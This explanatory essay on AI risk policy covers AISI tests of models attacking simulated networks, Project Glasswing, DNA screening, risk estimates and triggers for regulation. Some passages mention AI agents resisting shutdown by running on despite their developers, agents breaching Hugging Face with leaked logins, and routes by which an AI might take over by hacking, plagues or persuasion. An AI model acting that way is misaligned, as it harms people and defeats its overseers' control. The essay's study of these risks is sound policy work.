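Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be "downstream" of the model, in the systems an attacker would have to get past. Suppose a criminal uses AI to break into a large company. The criminal searches social media for employees who share personal details, sends one of them a tailored email that links to a fake login page, and logs in with the stolen password. The model can't distinguish this email from marketing, because only the criminal's own program connects the steps. But a mail filter can catch the email, a browser can warn about the fake page, and the company's computers can block the intruder. These defences were developed over decades against human fraudsters, and they don't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

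The argument is weaker for requests that have few innocent explanations. Millions of people need persuasive emails, but hardly anyone outside a few laboratories needs complete instructions for making a virus spread more easily, so a developer can block such requests with little effect on ordinary users. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that refusals deter casual attackers.

Refusals can also hurt defenders. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or repair it. If developers made their models useless at finding flaws, the people who maintain hospital and power-grid software would lose a valuable tool.

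### Do bug-finding tools help attackers or defenders?

The offence-defence balance describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use automated bug-finding tools as an example of a capability that helped defenders. These tools include fuzzers, which feed a program huge amounts of malformed input until it breaks, often exposing a security flaw. Fuzzers have been far better at this than people for years, and anyone can download one for free. Yet they became mainly a defensive tool, because defenders had fuller access to the software they were testing and paid for much of the tools' development. Google has since added language models to its own fuzzers, which helps it find more flaws.

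Whether AI will follow the same pattern depends partly on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a tool finds 95 of them. If the tool always finds the same 95, a defender who repairs them leaves nothing for an attacker with the same tool to find. But if each search has a 95 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, the defender will miss about five, and the attacker will probably find nearly all of those. A second search by the defender would reduce the average number left to 0.25. Defenders can therefore keep the advantage if they search first and repeatedly, but they have to pay for the searches and make the repairs.

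Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier changes caused harm. In February 2000, for example, a 15-year-old Canadian knocked Yahoo, Amazon and eBay offline. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be most at risk.

### Attacks on undefended networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker who is already inside must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best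 model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises that test one skill at a time. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also took over a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had got stuck. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber task the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models beat that trend. The estimate is uncertain, partly because only six of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

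These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no staff watching for intruders and no software to block them, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say how it would perform against a well-defended one. The tests therefore don't show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The results are most worrying for organisations whose networks resemble the simulated ones, such as a small hospital with old software and no security staff.

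The AI Security Institute also tried using AI for defence. Its staff spent two weeks using several leading models to search a test copy of their own research platform for security problems. They found and fixed some real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But the institute employs security experts who could direct the models and judge the results, and a school usually doesn't.

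### Was Project Glasswing a restriction?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it would share the model through Project Glasswing with selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic explained that abilities like the model's would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. Organisations that joined when the scheme expanded in June had to meet certain requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

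The release combined restriction with resilience. Anthropic exercised central control as the developer by deciding who could use the model, and the partners used the time to strengthen their defences. The flaws would still have been there when a competitor caught up if Anthropic had withheld the model from everyone, while an immediate release to everyone could have let attackers start searching on the same day as defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor call the project important but insufficient. One company can gain only a little time alone, since GPT-5.5 matched the first Mythos result on The Last Ones within weeks.

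Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that by May the partners had found far more flaws than they could repair. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details others would need to check its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

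Some partners did better. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in version 148. This is good evidence that Mythos improved on the earlier model, but it isn't evidence against Schneier's claim about competitors.

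Mozilla controls Firefox, and most copies update themselves. A hospital scanner, however, may run on old software that only its manufacturer can change, and the hospital may not be able to spare the machine for a day. In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a repair two months earlier, but it didn't protect hospitals that hadn't installed it. The worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, and hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. America's National Security Agency had kept the attack method it used secret, but somebody leaked it.

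### DNA orders, dangerous materials and masks

Biological attackers need physical materials, so governments have more places to stop them. In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening DNA orders better, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures work the same way whether an attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook.

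Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually order the DNA from a company. In 2017 Canadian scientists revealed that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA that cost about $100,000. Companies can screen orders by comparing each one with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Screening is much less intrusive than monitoring everyone who asks an AI model about biology.

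But screening would miss some attackers. An attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen, make the DNA on a benchtop machine, or divide an order between several companies so that none of them sees the whole sequence. AI can also help disguise an order. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. Updated versions of the software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

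Controls on purchases also do little against people who already have legitimate access. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. And ordinary laboratory supplies are much harder for governments to track than rare pathogens, because thousands of harmless researchers buy them every day.

Defences are therefore also needed after a release, and several partial ones can together stop an outbreak that none would stop alone. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and 1,000 people are infected at the start. Cleaner indoor air halves the spread, and masks and staying at home reduce it by 40 per cent.

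| Defences in use | People each case infects | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 59 million |
| Masks and staying at home | 1.8 | 357,000 |
| Cleaner air | 1.5 | 58,000 |
| Both | 0.9 | 350 |

Real outbreaks are less regular than this, and people would have to keep using the defences everywhere. An attacker could also choose a germ that spreads by a route other than the air. But air filters and stocks of masks would also be useful in a natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted even if AI never helped anyone make a biological weapon.

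### Six months of warning and eighteen months of work

Defenders need time to prepare. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, calls the time they have an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she defines it as the gap between the best models and those that are widely available. During that gap, people can prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do.

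Toner rejects permanent nonproliferation because any fixed level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. But she supports limited restrictions that delay a capability's spread, because they give people more time to prepare defences. Better forecasts also give people more time, by letting them start work before the capability exists.

Suppose a closed model learns to break into a common type of hospital system, and an open model can do the same six months later. Nine hundred hospitals use the system, and repairing them all at 50 a month takes eighteen months. When the open model appears, 600 hospitals are still vulnerable, and the last repair is a year away. Those hospitals are exposed for a combined 3,600 months.

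| Change | Hospitals still vulnerable when the open model appears | Total exposure in hospital-months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 3,600 |
| A forecast lets work start six months earlier | 300 | 900 |
| A restriction delays the open model by six months | 300 | 900 |
| Both the forecast and the restriction | 0 | 0 |
| Repairs go twice as fast | 300 | 450 |

A short delay can thus be valuable even if it is long enough for only part of the repairs, provided the repairs continue. If the hospitals do nothing, a six-month delay only postpones the attacks. The table counts all hospitals equally, so officials could reduce the harm further by starting with the largest or most vulnerable.

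A six-month lead is realistic. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on the simulated network The Last Ones. Open models are also cheap to run. One long attempt, whether or not it succeeded, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The AI Security Institute warned that its earlier measurements of the lag don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

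The threat also changes while hospitals make their repairs. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about fourteenfold in eighteen months. A hospital that finishes its planned repairs on time may face attacks that nobody foresaw when the work began. Being able to install any repair within days would protect it better than a single large programme.

Warnings can also come too early. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps beginners make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. The laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit to beginners. But a government that responded to her warning by buying masks and improving its vaccine factories would have lost little, since both are useful anyway, while one that banned open models would have given up their benefits to guard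 against a danger that had not yet arrived.

### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) updates the defensive acceleration programme he proposed in 2023. It is a version of differential technological development in which protection must not depend on giving a central authority more power. He thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, because when it is hard, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or somebody offers to protect them and then stays in charge permanently. He adds that the central authority can also be dangerous, and blames centralised judgment for the World Health Organization's years-long failure to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

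His plan starts from the ways an AI might take over. It could hack computers, so he wants software that engineers can prove to be secure. It could release a plague, so he wants air filters, portable virus tests and vaccine recipes that any modern medical facility could use. It could persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another, so he wants tools such as Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts on the social network X.

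The best objection Buterin received was that the defences may arrive too late if very powerful AI is only a few years away, unless someone also slows the danger. He first suggests making people liable for the harm their AI does. Users, developers and companies offering AI as a service could all share the liability. So could the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. But a small hospital may be unable to afford better security or the damages, so it would also need help.

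If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could exempt its own army. Consumer devices would be unaffected.

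This is a form of central control, although Buterin designed it to be hard to abuse. Any one of the three bodies could stop nearly all large-scale AI, or threaten to do so to get something else it wanted. He accepts the pause only as a stopgap, because he expects whatever needs a supercomputer today to run on a laptop five years later. So even a strong opponent of concentrated power thinks defences might need a restriction to give them time.

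### When defences are not enough

Resilience depends on many agencies and organisations acting together. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work, because decades of added procedures have given many people the power to block a decision. In May 2026 they could not point to any concrete federal action, even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Resilience has so far been hard to get started, although their objection that nonproliferation is hard to enforce is fair.

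Toner is more hopeful, because cities, companies and individuals can start building defences without a national law or an international treaty. This helps in computer security, where a hospital that protects its own systems also protects its patients. It helps less in biology, because a country that screens every DNA order can still suffer a pandemic that began in a country that doesn't.

Some dangers may have no adequate defence. Bostrom thinks this could be true of nuclear weapons, and nobody knows whether it will be true of future biological weapons. On loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that defences against human attackers would also work against a misaligned AI. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports them, because the agents got in with login details that ordinary security practice would have removed. Toner doesn't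 extend her argument that far, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. She also doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. Extra time helps against a threat with no defence only if researchers can use it to find one.

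## How should governments act when experts disagree about the risk?

Governments have to decide what to spend on defences, and whether to restrict AI while they build them, before anyone can say how likely a catastrophe is. They could maximise expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each policy, and choosing the policy with the highest total. They could instead take precautions against the worst case, as Jonas advised, or prefer policies that do reasonably well whichever side is right. Only the first approach explicitly requires a probability of catastrophe, but the other two are hard to apply without one.

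### How far apart are the estimates?

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its latest survey, in December 2024, researchers estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023, and a mean of 18.3 per cent. About a quarter of the researchers gave at least 25 per cent.

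Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and researchers worried about AI may have been more likely to do so. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses a related complaint, that people dropped out of the 2023 survey partway through. It reports that 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, but this figure doesn't account for people who ignored the invitation. Some of the 2024 answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't give even odds of every occupation being automated until 2098.

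Other groups gave very different answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor's July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, gives the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question as AI Impacts to people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard.

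| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38 per cent |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3 per cent |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | 5 per cent |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power | 10 per cent |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or similar loss of power | 40 to 60 per cent |

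Individual estimates of the risk range from below 0.01 per cent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects more recent estimates from people who have worked at leading companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

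Estimates of the risk differ partly because people count different things as catastrophes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. In that study, losses of more than $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large.

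Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary far less than people's do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models. The median answer was 10.0 per cent, and the middle nine tenths of answers were between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Developers probably trained the models on many of the same articles and surveys, so their agreement is little evidence about the risk.

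### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think officials should ignore estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of a reference class, meaning a group of similar drivers. A poker player can calculate the odds from a precise model of the game. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method works for an AI catastrophe. People have proposed the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes, but neither shows whether anyone could build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

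Data on the harm AI has done so far don't settle the disagreement. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but the trend would describe today's AI rather than the future systems people fear.

Officials might still rely on the personal judgment of a forecaster with a good record, so Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a record could show that someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows an event's true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. They calculate that, with a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would score better.

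So many questions are needed partly because the two forecasters answer different ones, and only one question in a hundred is about a rare event. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1 per cent, roughly a thousand would be enough. The more serious objection is that no number of questions about floods or coups would show that a forecaster's skill carries over to AI.

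The AI Futures Project replies that the risk of nuclear war is also very hard to estimate, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't call it speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The project accepts that AI is harder to forecast, but considers this a difference of degree.

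Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that people who avoid numbers are still making forecasts. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one. In a survey from October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a third of 103 researchers found it "somewhat plausible" that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years. One researcher might have taken that phrase to mean a 5 per cent chance and another a 50 per cent chance.

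Decisions also imply probabilities. If a restriction is worth imposing whenever the risk exceeds 1 per cent, a government that rejects it is acting as though the risk were no higher than that. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the government may doubt that the restriction would work. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident about the direction of the effect if nobody can reliably estimate the risk.

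Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In the same interview, he said that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Narayanan and Kapoor would treat the first remark as a reason to ignore the second. A more modest conclusion is that officials should not base a policy on the 10 per cent figure, but should find out whether their decision would change if the true figure were 1 per cent or 20.

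### A worked example

Suppose a restriction halves the probability p of a catastrophe that would do 1,000 units of harm, however harm is measured. The restriction also causes 1 unit of harm through lost benefits and adds a 0.2 per cent chance of a tyranny that would do 1,000 units of harm.

Expected benefit = ½ × p × 1,000 = 500p

Expected cost = 1 + (0.002 × 1,000) = 3

The restriction is worthwhile only if 500p is more than 3, so p must exceed 0.6 per cent. If the added chance of tyranny is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 21 units and p must exceed 4.2 per cent.

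The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent is below both thresholds, and the AI researchers' 10 per cent is above both. The AI experts' 3 per cent is between the two thresholds, so people who share that estimate can still disagree about central control, depending on how far they trust those who would run the restriction.

The example also shows why enormous stakes aren't enough to justify a restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some catastrophist reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. If extinction is bad enough, any chance of preventing it seems to outweigh everything else. But if a permanent tyranny is equally bad, the risk of causing one also carries enormous weight. Raising the harm of both disasters from 1,000 units to a million lowers the thresholds only to 0.4 and 4 per cent.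 The choice then depends on whether the restriction removes more risk than it adds.

These thresholds depend heavily on how well the restriction works. If it cuts p by a tenth instead of a half, they rise to 3 and 21 per cent. If the restriction makes a catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, no value of p justifies it.

The calculation can't settle how bad a tyranny is compared with extinction, which is partly a moral question. Officials also can't simply use a survey result for p, because p in the example is the risk without the restriction, and researchers who answer a survey may already be allowing for what they expect governments to do. Another reader of the 2024 essay doubted that anyone could define a baseline without precautions, because companies try to make AI controllable anyway to sell it.

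### Precaution against AI and against control

The strictest version of the worst-case rule ignores probabilities and selects the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the example, this rule rejects the restriction. A catastrophe is still possible after its probability has halved, and society would then lose at least 1,001 units instead of 1,000. The rule would reject the restriction even if p were 50 per cent, because it does not count a lower probability of catastrophe as a benefit.

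Catastrophists therefore need a milder rule, such as acting once the probability of disaster passes a threshold. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) examines such a rule for a different problem, whether AI systems can suffer. It argues that people can't apply the rule with confidence if they can't tell which side of the threshold a case is on. It also stresses that the rule justifies only relatively cheap measures. For catastrophic risk, the same limit would favour audits over a worldwide ban.

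Some people think the risk from AI has already passed the threshold of what is tolerable. IDM reports that many risk management frameworks treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, found that most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey.

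A threshold for acting on a risk has to apply to the remedy too. Someone who would act against a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe should also reject a policy that adds a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, unless the policy prevents something worse or more likely. A mistaken restriction also has more ordinary harms. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a treaty to stop progress towards superintelligence. Wrongly refusing to sign risks extinction, while wrongly signing risks losing medical, scientific and economic benefits and falling behind countries that stay out or cheat. The first mistake is far worse, but not necessarily more likely.

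The AI Futures Project defends precaution with the example of Covid. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate about the new virus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. The growthers were right. The project concludes that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were sure they were safe, though it accepts that other scares came to nothing.

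The growthers, who warned early that Covid would spread quickly, could point to case numbers that were rising every week. There is no comparable count for AI takeovers. Covid therefore supports acting early on signs that anyone can check more than it supports acting on experts' intuitions alone.

### Policies that work under either view

Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between experts who disagree is unlikely to work, because some measures that reduce the risks one side worries about increase the risks the other side worries about. A partial restriction on open-weight models, for instance, could concentrate the market and still fail to contain a superintelligence. They prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

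In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI's effects on society are harder to predict than its abilities. In 2021 Kokotajlo published predictions for the next five years. His predictions about the technology proved remarkably accurate, but he was mostly wrong about its social effects, even about the direction of change, as he later conceded.

Suppose audits cost 0.1 units, cut the risk by a tenth and add no risk of tyranny. The table compares the expected net gain, in units, from audits and from the restriction.

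| Risk of catastrophe without either measure | Audits | Restriction that adds a 0.2 per cent chance of tyranny | Restriction that adds a 2 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 per cent | 0.3 | −1.1 | −19.1 |
| 3 per cent | 2.9 | 12 | −6 |
| 10 per cent | 9.9 | 47 | 29 |

Audits produce a gain in every row, so they are a robust choice. But if the risk is 10 per cent, they produce a far smaller gain than either restriction. The reader who asked Narayanan and Kapoor about uncertainty made a similar point, that policies should also help if the risk is high. A government that adopts only the measures everyone accepts is acting as if the risk is fairly low.

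When experts disagree about the risk, a government can prepare to do more later. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build institutions that would be useful in many futures. It assumes that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years, that its abilities and risks are deeply uncertain, and that some government oversight is inevitable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives similar advice, but warns that if AI reaches human level as early as some company leaders forecast, many preparations may not be ready in time.

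Keeping options open can also conflict with spreading AI widely. AI Futures Project asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This is a fair challenge to the claim that wider access always makes a society better able to respond. But having only a few large banks would also make it easier for a bad government to cut its critics off from banking, so officials need to decide in advance who could use any emergency power and when it would end.

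### May a state restrict people because of a disputed belief?

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to restrictions doesn't depend on consequences. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A state that banned blasphemy to save its citizens from hell would break this principle, because many reasonable people don't believe in hell. Narayanan and Kapoor think a ban on open-weight models would be wrong for a similar reason if it relied on a forecast that nobody could justify to the people who would lose from the ban. They place the burden of proof on those who want the restriction. In their experience, many opponents of California's SB 1047 objected mainly because they found the justifications for it unconvincing.

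Defenders of restrictions can reply that a developer puts other people at risk. Liberals since John Stuart Mill have accepted that a state may restrict conduct that harms others. Someone who blasphemes at home endangers nobody else, but a company that trains a dangerous model exposes millions of people to a risk they never agreed to. Those people could reasonably reject the belief that the model is safe, so a government that leaves the company alone also imposes a disputed belief on them.

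This reply works only if the danger is real, which the two sides dispute. If a claim of danger were enough, a government could ban almost anything. People also disagree about how dangerous nuclear power stations are, and states license them, but experts on both sides can examine the same records of radiation and reactor faults. Some AI rules have more evidence of this kind behind them than others. The attack on Hugging Face supports stricter rules for testing agents, whereas the case for a worldwide ban on larger models relies much more on forecasts.

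AI Futures Project also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of inconsistency, because they want governments to take biased software and the erosion of social trust seriously but have no precise model of those risks. Rules to reduce those risks would limit freedom too. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that researchers have already documented biased software, and that most rules against it are milder than a ban. This answer is less convincing for social trust, because it is still unclear whether AI will do it more harm than good.

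### What do both sides accept?

In July 2025 several people from the two camps met at a workshop and spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years. They failed to find any. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, set out what they agreed on. Their co-authors included Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In the joint essay, which Asterisk magazine published, both camps support these measures:

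- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during training and at the end of it.
- The law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who study AI safety.
- Governments should employ experts who can evaluate models and follow the industry.
- Researchers should keep working on alignment, but everyone should treat each AI system as possibly misaligned and rely on other defences too.
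- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.
- AI products should generally spread through the economy, because people benefit from them and learn from using them.
- Governments should watch for rapid, secret improvement of AI inside a company.

Some of these measures are demanding. Compulsory disclosure needs a law, and a rule against autonomous control of critical systems would limit what companies and armies may do. But none of the measures would let one authority decide who may build AI.

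The agreement also holds only for now. *AI 2027* says it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems, once someone has rigorously shown that they are safe. It also says alignment is essential for AI that outperforms people at almost everything, because other controls would probably fail against it. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those other controls.

### What evidence should trigger stronger measures?

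Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong artificial general intelligence within the next decade. Kapoor and colleagues define it as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people.

Both camps thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so record test scores would not be a good trigger for government action. Both also thought failures at tasks like booking a flight might still be common in 2029, so such failures wouldn't refute the catastrophists.

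Events are most informative when one side expects them and the other doesn't. Hickman imagines someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at only 1 per cent. She suggests that such an attack might raise this person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand.

By the rules of probability, an event to which someone gave a 1 per cent chance can make any of their other estimates at most 100 times higher, so it could raise an estimate of one in a million only to one in 10,000. To reach the 0.6 per cent threshold in the worked example, the same person would need to see something they had given a chance of no more than 1 in 6,000. One shocking incident will therefore seldom change a consistent sceptic's mind, which is a good reason to agree on triggers beforehand.

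The table gives some possible triggers.

| Evidence | Stronger measure it could justify | Who would have the evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Agents keep running for weeks despite their developer's efforts to stop them | A pause in training more capable agents | The developer and the owners of the computers |
| AI research keeps accelerating without more staff or computers | Limits on automated AI research | AI companies |
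| Beginners with AI succeed far more often than others in a new biology trial | A ban on releasing the weights of models with that ability | The researchers who ran the trial |
| AI does most of the work of several professions without supervision | Licences for the most capable systems | Employers and national statisticians |

Officials may not hear about the first two in time. The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that this duty has important limits. It recommends that regulators interpret the law according to its purpose, so that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face are reported.

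Someone also has to judge whether the evidence meets the test. AI companies know most about their own models, but would lose money if they confirmed that the test had been met. A president could decide quickly, but might use the power to punish one company or spare another. An expert panel would be slower, and whoever chose its members could largely determine the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend adversarial collaborations, in which researchers with opposing views design a study together. A legislature could apply the same idea to triggers. It could vote on each test and the measure that would take effect if the test were met, then appoint a panel with equal numbers from both camps to decide only whether the evidence meets the test. The measure could expire after a year unless the legislature renewed it. Sceptics who had accepted the test in advance would find it harder to call the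 restriction illegitimate. The panel would also need a legal right to inspect AI companies, rather than relying on their permission as the investigators of the July attack did.
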